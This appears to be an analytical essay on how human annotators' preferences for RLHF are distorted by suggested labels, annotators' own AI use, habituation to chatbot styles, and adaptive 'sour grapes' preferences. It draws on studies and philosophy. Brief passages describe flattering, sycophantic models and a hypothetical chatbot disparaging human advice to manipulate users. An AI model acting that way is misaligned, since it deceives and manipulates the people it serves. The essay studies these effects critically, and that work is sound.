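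The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs almost destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the clearest winners left most of it intact. Annotators also have the least reason to resist a suggestion when a pair is close.

Real suggestions push labels towards the suggested choice rather than reversing them at random. Suppose 40% of annotators would choose A without help. If a third of all annotators follow "Suggested choice: A" and the rest decide as before, A's share rises to 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4, or 60%. The best-fitting gap goes from about 0.4 in favour of B to about 0.4 in favour of A, whereas random errors would have moved it towards zero without changing the winner. If the developer collects the test labels with the same suggestions on the screen, the reward model will predict them well, for the same reason that GPT-4's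 F1 scores rose. Wu's thresholds of 16% and 33% are therefore a poor guide to how much anchoring a dataset can tolerate, and none of his experiments measured how often annotators' labels follow a suggestion.

### Teaching people which question to answer

Some influence on annotators is deliberate. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to express their preferences in the form a learning algorithm assumes. Participants watched pairs of short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid and said which clip they preferred. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained points for collecting coins and reaching its destination.

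Algorithms usually assume that people favour the clip with the higher score. People may instead favour the clip with the better decisions, judged by how far each move falls short of the best one available. The researchers call this measure regret. In their lottery example, winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was still a mistake. Someone who holds both views has one set of values but could answer "Which do you prefer?" either way.

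The researchers tried three kinds of influence. Displaying each clip's score or regret moved people's choices towards the measure shown. Teaching people to calculate one of the measures had the same effect, though each group had only 10 people. Changing the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards the score, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them only slightly towards regret. When people learned a measure in one game and then judged clips from another, learning the score still influenced their choices but learning regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them.

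A closer fit between people's choices and the algorithm's assumption usually helped the algorithm learn what the game rewarded. However, after people had learned to judge by the score, the algorithm learned the rewards poorly from their choices, even though those choices fitted its assumption closely.

This could be instruction or distortion. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people express their values without changing the values themselves. That is plausible in their game, because they had taught everyone beforehand how many points each coin and move was worth and could check whether the algorithm recovered those numbers. That check isn't available for a chatbot's answer about rice, which has no known point values.

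A reasonable test is whether annotators can still answer either way. If Ana and Chloe are asked "Which answer is better supported by its sources?", they know what to compare but still decide for themselves. This wording also leaves less room for the conflicting readings of "helpful" that Ghafouri and colleagues worry about. Training annotators with feedback until they choose headings would decide the answer in advance. That is acceptable if their job is to extend the designers' judgement, but it defeats the purpose if the developer wants to find out whether readers like headings. Even a fair question narrows what the label means, because Ana may prefer to read an answer other than the one she judges better supported.

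### Workers who consult a model of their own

Annotators can also get suggestions from AI tools that the developer didn't provide. Cox's reports of dismissals at OpenAI's suppliers show that some contractors use AI to do their work, but not how many. Researchers have estimated how common this is among crowdworkers, though mostly for written answers. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a later survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used them for open-ended questions. In their own survey of 155 researchers, nine admitted using AI to answer it.

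More recent measurements vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded when people copied questions and pasted in answers. From these records and people's own admissions, they suspected that 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a model. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect organised fraud, because 41% of participants there came from closely related internet addresses. Both figures include people who may have used a model only to tidy their grammar.

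Simple measures against AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting but still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI. About another 29% gave answers that were useless for other reasons, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

It's unclear how much of this applies to preference labels. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether the people they suspected of using a model had also used one for the multiple-choice questions. Only 67% of these people answered a multiple-choice comprehension check correctly, compared with 91% of the others. The leading chatbots passed the same check easily, which suggests that many of these people were clicking carelessly instead of using a model.

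A worker who copies a model's choice between A and B is harder to catch than one who pastes its prose, because a single letter has no style. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing workers with one another. The developer first has a model label the same questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Among the questions where the model chose A, for example, two people who are really judging should agree on the same question more often than their answers to different questions match. The score measures this extra agreement, and it is near zero for someone who copies the model, because they give the same answer throughout the group.

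This method works best against people who copy a model on some questions and judge the rest honestly, or who copy it throughout. The researchers found that it could not rule out cleverer ways of cheating. An annotator who honestly shared the model's taste on every question would also get the same score as one who copied it. A developer who dropped low scorers to remove cheats could therefore also lose some of the people whose tastes models had influenced most.

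### Comparisons without a suggestion

The experiments on suggested labels don't show that ordinary preference data has the same problem, because annotators in an ordinary pairwise comparison see two answers and no recommended choice. But small cues can still sway people. Wu recounts a 1977 experiment with four identical pairs of stockings, in which people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position. Developers can correct for position by showing each answer on the left half the time, but they can't use this method to correct for a style that nearly every answer shares.

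A shared style may do less harm than it seems to, though. If familiarity raises the appeal of both answers equally, it cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. Familiarity would matter when one answer is more familiar to annotators than the other, as with the headings in Answer A and the plain paragraph in Answer B.

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether seeing model-written answers shifts a person's next judgement towards their style, though some studies come close. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that raters tended to prefer scientific passages a language model had rewritten, especially for clarity and excitement, but the rewritten passages may simply have been clearer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that general readers preferred a prompted model's writing to human authors' writing, while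 readers with a master's degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human writing. These groups differ in training and probably in much else, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exposure to models.

Exposure to AI writing seems to change what people notice. According to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who often wrote with language models identified 93% of AI-written articles and mislabelled only 3% of human-written ones. Four people who never used the models for writing did little better than chance. But recognising a style doesn't mean liking it, and frequent users might notice it because it annoys them.

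Researchers could test for anchoring directly with a simple experiment. Half of a group of annotators would read 30 model-written answers, and the other half would read 30 human-written answers matched for content. Everyone would then compare the same new pairs, with no suggestion on the screen. If the groups chose differently straight away, that would be evidence of anchoring on style. If they still differed weeks later, the reading would have changed their taste more lastingly, as habituation does.

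## Habituation: how repeated exposure changes what people want

Chloe chose Answer A with no suggestion on her screen. Two years of daily use seem to have made her like a style that once irritated her, which is an example of habituation.

Psychologists often use "habituation" more narrowly, for a response that weakens with repetition, as when someone who moves in beside a railway stops noticing the trains. Chloe's irritation faded in this way. But her liking also grew, which is closer to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like something more just because it is familiar. Since repetition can either dull a response or increase liking, a developer can't assume that people who have seen a lot of a style will want more of it.

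### Liking, wanting and finding useful

Chloe's choice of A could express at least three attitudes. She may like the answer, meaning she enjoys reading it. She may want answers of that kind, meaning she seeks them out or misses them when they are gone. Or she may judge the answer useful because it helps her do something. These attitudes usually go together, but many people keep checking their phones long after they stop enjoying it.

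The third attitude matters for Chloe because exposure may have taught her a skill. If two years of practice have made her quicker at finding advice under a heading, answers with headings are more useful to her than they used to be, even though she can't explain why.

Preference data mixes liking, wanting and usefulness. A thumbs-up right after an answer probably reflects liking or usefulness, while a user's return the next day also reflects wanting. If liking falls while wanting rises, a developer who trains on ratings and one who trains on return visits will draw opposite conclusions about the same users.

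### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Much of what researchers know about people's preferences among AI models comes from single sessions (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*). *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examined the effects of a month of conversations, varying how "relationship-seeking" the chatbot was. The most relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user, while the least relationship-seeking were formal and impersonal.

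The researchers did this with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. By multiplying the pattern by a number from −1 to +1, they could make the model colder or warmer in small steps. The method also kept the model's manner steady when a user asked it to behave differently, which written instructions often fail to do.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of chatbot warmth, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

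After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. The warm versions led the cold ones by 11 points in the first session and by 4 points in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps between those sessions, the changes total about 3.2 and 3.6 points, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold versions. That change most resembles Chloe's history, although she came to like the friendly manner.

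Warmth made no difference to how helpful people found the chatbot. The average gap was 0.2 points and did not change reliably over the month. In another longitudinal study, *Tailored to you* (2026), participants saw the chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over the sessions, whichever version they used. They may have learned to ask better questions, or come to trust the answers more even though the answers were no better.

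In the steering trial, wanting followed a different course from liking. After four weeks, people who had talked to warm versions of the chatbot rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than people who had talked to cold versions, after adjusting for their initial ratings. They were also 6 points sadder when a week's conversations ended. That sadness grew over the month in every group, but mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the increase may have been a reaction to the ending rather than a steadily growing craving. Over the month, people also felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and the warm versions had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

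Kirk, Davidson and colleagues also looked for individuals whose liking fell while their sadness at stopping rose, and put 23% of participants in this group. They estimate that one additional person falls into it for every 23 who talk to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. I am wary of that estimate because it depends on trends across only four weekly ratings, the last taken just before participants lost access to the chatbot.

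Participants were randomly assigned to a warm or a cold chatbot, so the narrowing lead and the 5.8-point difference are good evidence of what warmth does. Talking for a month or only once was not randomly assigned, because these were separate studies that people signed up for. Among people who had a single session, warmth made no detectable difference to the wish for companionship a month later (1.3 points). Repetition could explain the contrast with the month-long group, but so could timing, because the month-long group answered just after their last conversation and the single-session group answered after weeks without the chatbot.

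The trial suggests that exposure can create demand, since people who had used a warm chatbot were readier to seek out more of the same. If that demand shows up in their ratings, a developer who trains on them is partly responding to its own earlier product. But exposure can also reduce a model's appeal. Newcomers favored warmth by 11 points, while people who had used a warm chatbot for a month favored it by only 4. The preference shaped by exposure is therefore better evidence of how users will feel after a month.

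### What a single conversation can change

Much shorter exposure can also shift a choice, at least for a while. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had wanted a human.

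People more likely learned something than formed a habit, since five minutes is hardly long enough to form one. Before the conversation, participants on average expected a human to be more supportive than an AI but also more judgemental, and some may have found the AI more supportive than they expected. The conversation shaped their later preference, but they also knew the options better than when they first chose, as Mill's test requires.

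Shi and colleagues also followed 981 people through 28 days of short daily conversations, in a study with OpenAI. Preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This fits the steering trial, where emotional topics raised the wish for future companionship by 7.5 points compared with political ones. It suggests that hours of exposure may be a poor measure of how far annotators' preferences have moved. Someone who compares answers about spreadsheets all day may change less than someone who talks to a chatbot about her divorce for ten minutes each evening.

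### The words evaluators favour

Companionship is very different from headings and citations. The closest evidence on style concerns individual words, such as "delve", which chatbots use far more than people used to. In abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, suspected that annotators were partly responsible for ChatGPT's overuse of words like "delve". If annotators slightly preferred answers containing such words, preference training would teach models to use them more. To test this, they asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, only one of which contained such words. The result was inconclusive. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, people chose the other abstract about 58% of the time, and the remaining words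 made no clear difference. The researchers had also told ChatGPT to work particular words into the text, which can make an abstract worse whether or not readers like those words.

Their follow-up avoided this problem. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of a small Llama model, one with preference training and one without, by having them continue nearly 10,000 abstracts from 2020. The preference-trained model used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other, and also favoured "firstly", "reliance" and "underscore". The researchers then had the preference-trained model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts, discarded any that contained notorious words like "delve", and picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had many of the favoured words and the other had few.

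The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, since AI companies often hire annotators there. After they excluded nearly half for failing attention checks or answering too fast, 4,039 choices remained. People chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this result highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, even though each person made up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 56% and includes an even split. They report a strong result for this model because they tested whether the share differs from zero, when they should have tested whether it differs from 50%. The preference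 may be real, and even a tiny one could matter across millions of comparisons, but the evidence for it is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest.

People chose the version with more favoured words 46.6% of the time in pairs containing "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time in the rest. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" seems to have done earlier. If so, a word can lose its appeal once readers associate it with chatbots. However, people's opinions about AI writing don't reliably predict their ratings. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, the 20 experts tended to prefer model-improved passages even though they also voiced negative attitudes to language models.

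Even a firm preference for these words would not show that anyone learned it from a model. Almost all of the 21 words in the 2024 study were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so evaluators, who tend to be young, may have shared a taste that was already spreading. Evaluators in a hurry may also treat scholarly words as a sign of quality. A third possibility is that evaluators saw the words in chatbot answers and came to expect them. Evaluators would make the same choices under all three explanations, and Juzek and Ward don't report how much their participants had used chatbots. Both an existing taste and a learned one could be involved, if the first started the overuse and the second now sustains it.

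### Writing assistants and the opinions of their users

Researchers have better evidence that AI can change opinions, because they can control which way the AI leans. The strongest recent example is a March 2026 study in *Science Advances*, described in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In two experiments, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested completions from an AI that the researchers had biased towards one side.

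Afterwards, everyone rated their own position from 1 to 5. Those who had seen the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's side than those who hadn't, and even people who had accepted none of the suggestions shifted. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer like those on chatbots did little to protect them.

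*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how this happens, based on interviews with 19 writers and an analysis of 1,291 sessions of writing with AI. People often read suggestions before working out their own ideas, then elaborated on what they read. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. A writer who rejects a suggested sentence may still answer the point it raised.

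This shift in opinion happens in one sitting, so it is anchoring on a model's suggestion as much as habituation. To count as habituation, the change would have to build up over repeated use or outlast it, and a rating taken right after the essay can't show either. The experiments also used a deliberately biased AI and measured opinions on public policy, which differ from preferences between AI answers. The results are most relevant to annotators who judge political replies, a task for which a company might want a representative group. If members of that group have already written about the death penalty with the company's own assistant, their judgments may be less independent as a result.

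Satisfaction ratings may not show that anything has changed. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. Those who let it write much of the essay rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without a chatbot rated theirs, yet they were about as satisfied. Their essays were also 69% more likely to take a neutral position.

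The researchers did not randomly assign people to heavy use, so those who relied on the chatbot may have cared less about the topic to begin with. They also measured the positions the essays took, not what the writers believed afterwards. Still, a developer who collected only satisfaction scores would have concluded that the assistant was doing fine, even though the same users could have said what they had lost if asked.

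### How often people change their minds anyway

People's answers vary somewhat even without AI. In the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. The researchers did not test exposure to AI, so these figures roughly indicate how much inconsistency to expect without it.

The rate at which people randomly depart from their usual answers matters because much of this variation would look like an effect of exposure in a simple before-and-after study. Suppose each person departs from their usual answer 10% of the time. Two answers to the same question will differ whenever exactly one of them is a departure, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of the time. At departure rates of 6% and 20%, the figures are 11% and 32%. A developer who questioned annotators before and after a month of work could therefore find that nearly a fifth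 of their answers had changed, even if the work had no effect.

Random changes largely cancel out across a group, but habituation should push people in a common direction. If 60 of 100 annotators usually prefer headings and everyone departs from their usual answer 10% of the time, about 58 will choose headings on any given day, before or after the month. Evidence of habituation would be a rise from 58 to 70 among annotators who spent the month reading answers with headings, with no rise in a comparison group, rather than the number of annotators who switched.

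Keswani and colleagues found that models fitted to a person's answers in different sessions agreed less as the time between sessions grew, which suggests that ordinary change includes drift in some people as well as random variation. Kidney allocation is also a harder and more serious choice than the layout of an answer about rice, so the right figure for style could be higher or lower.

One study offers some evidence that people's tastes in AI answers last. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier to compare models without knowing which was which. Overall, the participants preferred models trained on the old ratings to a generic model.

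But the training had also made those models more flattering, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People seem to reward these traits in short tests no matter when researchers run them. Training on each person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's, so the preferences that lasted two years may have been mostly shared tastes.

### The demand for GPT-4o

The best-known case of users wanting a model they were used to involves GPT-4o, whose flattery OpenAI had curbed in April 2025. On 7 August that year, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some in the language of grief. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. He later wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology,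 and that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on had been a mistake.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after restoring it. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. By the time of the announcement, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

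The protests may partly reflect the steering trial's result on a larger scale. Exposure to GPT-4o may have made some users want it, which became visible when they lost access. Others had practical complaints because they had built their workflows on GPT-4o and lost them overnight, and some may have judged correctly that it was better for what they did. Nobody compared the protesters with similar people who had never used GPT-4o, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the demand came from habit.

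Neither the number of protesters nor the 0.1% figure shows how many people wanted the model. The protests overstate demand because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to write in. The 0.1% understates it because most users had no subscription and couldn't select GPT-4o, and those who could had to pick it over a newer default. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people.

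### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured whether long exposure to a model's style changes which of two answers a person picks, as it did for Chloe. The steering trial randomized exposure for a month but collected ratings of one chatbot at a time. The word-choice studies collected blind pairwise choices but did not control exposure. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes close to doing both. It includes a three-week trial with 12 sessions and a separate study in which 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, labeled Model A, B and C, and chose which to keep talking to. But the researchers recruited new people for the second study, so they did not test whether three weeks with one style changes which style people pick.

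A study that joined the two parts could recruit people who seldom use chatbots. For a month, half would get their everyday questions answered in Chloe's style, with a friendly opening and headings, and half would get the same content in plain paragraphs. Everyone would choose between new pairs of answers that differed only in style, without knowing their source, before the month, after it, and again after a break from the chatbot.

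The study would have to be large if the effect is as small as the one Juzek and Ward report. Researchers would need about 6,800 independent choices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 52.4% at the usual significance level, and more if each person made many of the choices. For a difference of five percentage points, they would need about 1,600 per group.

The researchers should also time people as they look for a fact in answers of each style. If people preferred headings after a month of seeing them and also found facts faster with them, they would have learned something from the exposure, and a developer would have an ordinary reason to give them headings. If they preferred headings but were no faster, habit would more likely explain the preference. A chatbot company could run most of this experiment on its own service, where it already shows different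 users different versions of its models.

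## Sour grapes: preferences that adapt to what is available

Chloe knew both styles and grew to like the one she saw every day. Dev, the annotator who dismissed Answer B because it read a little like a note from a neighbour, has only ever had answers from models. He may prefer model writing because he could get nothing else. Philosophers have argued about such preferences since the early 1980s, and many consider them a poor guide to how others should treat the people who hold them.

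Their standard example is a fable. In La Fontaine's version, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis. He would gladly eat them but can't reach them, so he says they are too green and fit only for boors. La Fontaine takes the fox's side, asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster (1983) called the fox's change of mind adaptive preference formation. The title chapter, *Sour grapes* (reissued 2016), criticizes utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. Suppose someone keeps the fox away from the grapes for good. By the utilitarian's standard, the fox loses nothing, since he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he was sure he would never get any. The exclusion produced his preference, so it is circular to defend the exclusion by citing that preference.

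In his preface to the 2016 edition, Richard Holton finds two complaints in Elster's discussion. The first is that if desires adapt without limit, whatever we do will satisfy them, so we can't use their satisfaction to decide what to do. The second is that it seems plain the fox would have done better if someone had given him the grapes, however well he copes without them.

Holton adds that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration, because the fox makes a factual mistake. A purer case would be a fox who simply stopped wanting grapes. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, thinks that difference decides whether anything has gone wrong. The Stoics and Epicureans taught that people are happier without desires they can't fulfil, and Breakey thinks giving such desires up is often wise, even when it happens half-consciously. He faults the fox for changing his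 belief about the grapes without any evidence. Similarly, a customer may be sensible to stop hoping for a human reply from a company that uses only chatbots, but he is fooling himself if he concludes that human staff never knew anything anyway.

### Changes that look similar

A fox who had eaten grapes from that vine and found them sour would have learned something about them, and he would still ignore them if someone lowered the vine. Elster's fox would take the grapes as soon as he could reach them. Ana's taste for citations is like the distaste of the fox who had tried the grapes. She learned from experience what sources are good for, and she would probably still want them no matter how many styles of answer she could choose from.

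People can also change their desires on purpose, which Elster calls character planning. A man whose doctor has forbidden sugar might train himself to enjoy unsweetened coffee. *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin, 1991) explains that Elster expected the two processes to affect preferences differently. Adaptation typically makes people think less of what they can't have, and they tend to dislike it more than they need to, whereas people who plan tend to think more of what they can have. Mongin finds this plausible but points out that Elster offered no test of it.

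Precommitment changes the options and leaves desires alone. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to go to the sirens when he heard them. Real cases can combine precommitment with character planning. Elster's example is a soldier who asks to go to the front, perhaps just to put himself in the fighting, or perhaps hoping it will make him braver. A writer who blocks chatbots on her laptop for a month is precommitting, and if she hopes to recover a taste for her own sentences, she is also planning her character.

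Manipulation requires someone else who sets out to change what a person wants. The fox wasn't manipulated, because nobody told him the grapes were sour. If a company had its chatbot disparage human advice so that users stopped looking for it, the company would be manipulating them, and this would be wrong even if human advice stayed easy to get. Dev's preference could have come from scarcity alone, without anyone intending it.

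### Influences the holder cannot see

Elster thinks that adaptation undermines a person's autonomy but that planning need not. However, Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, admits that he can't give a positive description of autonomous preferences, and instead lists processes that spoil them, including adaptation. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that if autonomy is whatever remains after we remove adaptive preferences and others like them, we can't say that adaptive preferences are bad because they lack autonomy.

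Colburn also rejects two obvious repairs. Adaptation can't be at fault simply because it is unconscious, since people seldom decide to become hungry or sleepy. Nor can the planner's desires be better because they match higher desires about what to want. A woman raised to obey her husband may earnestly want to stop resenting the washing-up, but this higher desire may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

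His own answer is covert influence, which explains a preference only while the person is unaware of it. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. People in the audience come to want ice cream and assume they are responding to its merits. If they find out about the adverts, they may still want some, but the adverts alone no longer explain the desire. Either they have their own reasons for wanting ice cream, or they now have an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that his only ground for thinking so is that they hang too high. Character planning is never covert on this account, since the planner knows what she is trying to do.

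Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. He suspects that Colburn confuses the causes of a preference with the reasons that justify it, and overlooks the difference between what started a preference and what sustains it. An advert may have made someone think of ice cream, but the taste is still a good reason to eat it. Bruckner also notes, crediting a referee, that people can adapt to their options with full awareness, so covert influence could at most explain what is wrong with some adaptive preferences.

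Bruckner seems right that a hidden cause doesn't make a preference bad. But developers can still use Colburn's idea to ask whether someone would keep a preference after learning where it came from. Chloe probably would, so the influence on her is merely unnoticed. Ben might not, because if he realised that "Suggested choice: A" was his only reason for thinking A better, he would have to look at the answers again.

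### Deprivation instead of self-deception

Economists and philosophers who study poverty worry less about how an adaptive preference formed than about what it leads people to put up with. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) recounts an example the economist Amartya Sen used, a survey of widows and widowers in India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. The widows were more often malnourished, yet only 2.5% of them called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers. A government that sent doctors wherever people complained most would have prioritized the widowers.

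The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that we can't recognise such cases by asking how a preference came about. A child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird has adapted to what is possible and is better off for it. Nussbaum thinks Elster lacks an account of the goods that people have a right to expect. In her capabilities approach, she lists these goods, including health, practical reason and emotional attachments, and asks whether people have a real opportunity to enjoy each one.

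Nussbaum never fully defines an adaptive preference. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, suggests a definition that would fit Nussbaum's later work. Under this definition, a person has an adaptive preference when she doesn't want something on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities and formed that attitude without a real opportunity to have the thing. Nussbaum's examples include Indian women who had no electricity, teachers or bus services and did not think this was bad, because they had never known anything else.

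The philosopher Serene Khader also connects adaptive preferences with harm to well-being. She worries that people who describe the deprived as lacking autonomy will stop listening to them. She also points out that deprived people's choices may be rational. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may care more about them than about herself, or may expect them to look after her later.

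Critics think the idea of adaptive preferences is disrespectful to the people it describes. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, discusses Jayamma, a woman Nussbaum met who carried bricks at a kiln for very low pay and did not protest. Nussbaum suggests that she had no sense of being wronged. Baber finds this speculative, arguing that Jayamma would gladly have taken a better job but saw no point in fretting about one she couldn't get. Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose, so on this view people can still prefer something they have stopped longing for, as the fox still prefers the grapes.

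Terlazzo's version of the complaint is about who gets to judge what is good for a person. Nussbaum wants governments to offer opportunities and leave people free to turn them down, so people can still live by their own convictions. But a state that officially lists what makes a life human also tells citizens who reject something on the list that they are wrong about their own lives. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raises the related worry that when disabled people say they are flourishing, Nussbaum's approach seems to dismiss what they say as mere coping.

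*What are Adaptive Preferences?* answers the charge by distinguishing what is good for a person from what justice entitles people to. A preference can be a poor guide to either. The widow who feeds her children first may know exactly what is best for her in a terrible situation. But her contentment is no reason to spend less on widows' health, and we can say so without calling her irrational. The paper's test is also less demanding than Nussbaum's. People's views about a central good can count even if they don't value it, but their rejection of it is reliable evidence only if they have had the chance to enjoy it.

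This distinction is also useful for preference training. A developer could give Dev the headings he likes without treating his label as a reason to make plain answers rarer for everyone. It would not have to decide that his taste is defective to do this.

### The argument applied to training

With the fable in mind, we can state an argument against training on some annotators' preferences:

1. If someone prefers one thing to another because the other was unavailable, that preference gives no independent reason to go on withholding the other.
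2. Some annotators prefer typical model answers because other kinds were unavailable to them.
3. Preference training treats their labels as independent reasons to produce more typical model answers and fewer of the other kinds.
4. To that extent, training on those labels is unjustified.

The principle about withholding is based on Elster's circle, and the word "independent" limits what the principle rules out. A developer may have an independent reason to avoid a kind of answer, such as its being less accurate. Training also can't make human-written answers available, because the model writes all of its own answers. It can only withhold features that human answers often have, such as plainness or a personal tone, or make the model less likely to suggest asking someone who knows. The principle also allows the developer to please Dev, and rules out only using his satisfaction as a reason to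 keep the alternative scarce.

Nobody has measured how many annotators have preferences of this kind. An annotator counts only if they lacked the alternative, prefer model answers because of that lack, and labelled differently as a result. Annotators mostly compare one model's answer with another's, so the alternative is usually missing from the screen, but they may have had it elsewhere. None of the studies of habituation took human writing away from people and checked whether they came to think less of it. Some annotators very likely meet all three conditions, but the argument has little practical force if only a handful do.

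Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose an answer with headings over a plain one, and 15 of the 70 do so only because they have never had plain answers. Elster's circle gives the developer grounds to set those 15 labels aside, but not to count them for the plain answer, because nobody knows what these annotators would have chosen with more experience. That leaves 55 labels for headings and 30 for the plain answer. The share choosing headings falls from 70% to about 65%, and the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores falls from about 0.85 to 0.61. Headings would lose their lead only if at least 40 of the 70 labels were adaptive.

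Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, assumes that people's preferences are not caused by the options they have. Elster objects that this is often false. The developer of a reward model need not make this assumption explicitly, but the usual training penalty does not depend on how an annotator came to have a preference, so Dev's label moves the scores by the same amount as Ana's. How training treats the labels also depends partly on the annotators' role. A developer that trains on the labels because it takes them to show what people want is treating them as independent reasons.

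If the annotators' job is to apply the designers' judgement, Dev's personal history matters only if it makes him worse at predicting what the designers would choose. The designers would have to defend their own taste for headings in some other way.

### Three histories for Dev

At least three histories would fit what the rice example tells us about Dev.

In one, Dev used to wish he could ask a person. The companies he dealt with offered only chatbots, and he had nobody at home to ask, so he began telling himself that ordinary people's advice was amateurish. His case is like the fox's, and the argument applies to it directly. Training on Dev's label would make neighbourly answers rarer because of a dislike that their rarity had caused.

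But Dev may never have thought about human answers. He may like the style he knows, much as people tend to like the music they have heard most. In that case he has no frustrated desire to get over, so Elster's explanation doesn't apply, and he is more like Nussbaum's women who had never had electricity. But electricity and teachers matter to people's lives in a way that a homely paragraph about rice does not. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* uses the music example for this sort of preference, which may be a poor guide to a person's good without raising any question of justice. Dev's label would tell a developer little about how much he might enjoy human writing, though it could still be a good guide to what he will enjoy tomorrow.

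The remaining possibility is that Dev has good grounds. His chatbots may have answered quickly and correctly for years, and he may have learned that headings help him find what he needs. He still fails Mill's test, so his view of human answers is a guess. But he has plenty of evidence about model answers, so his satisfaction with them isn't a guess.

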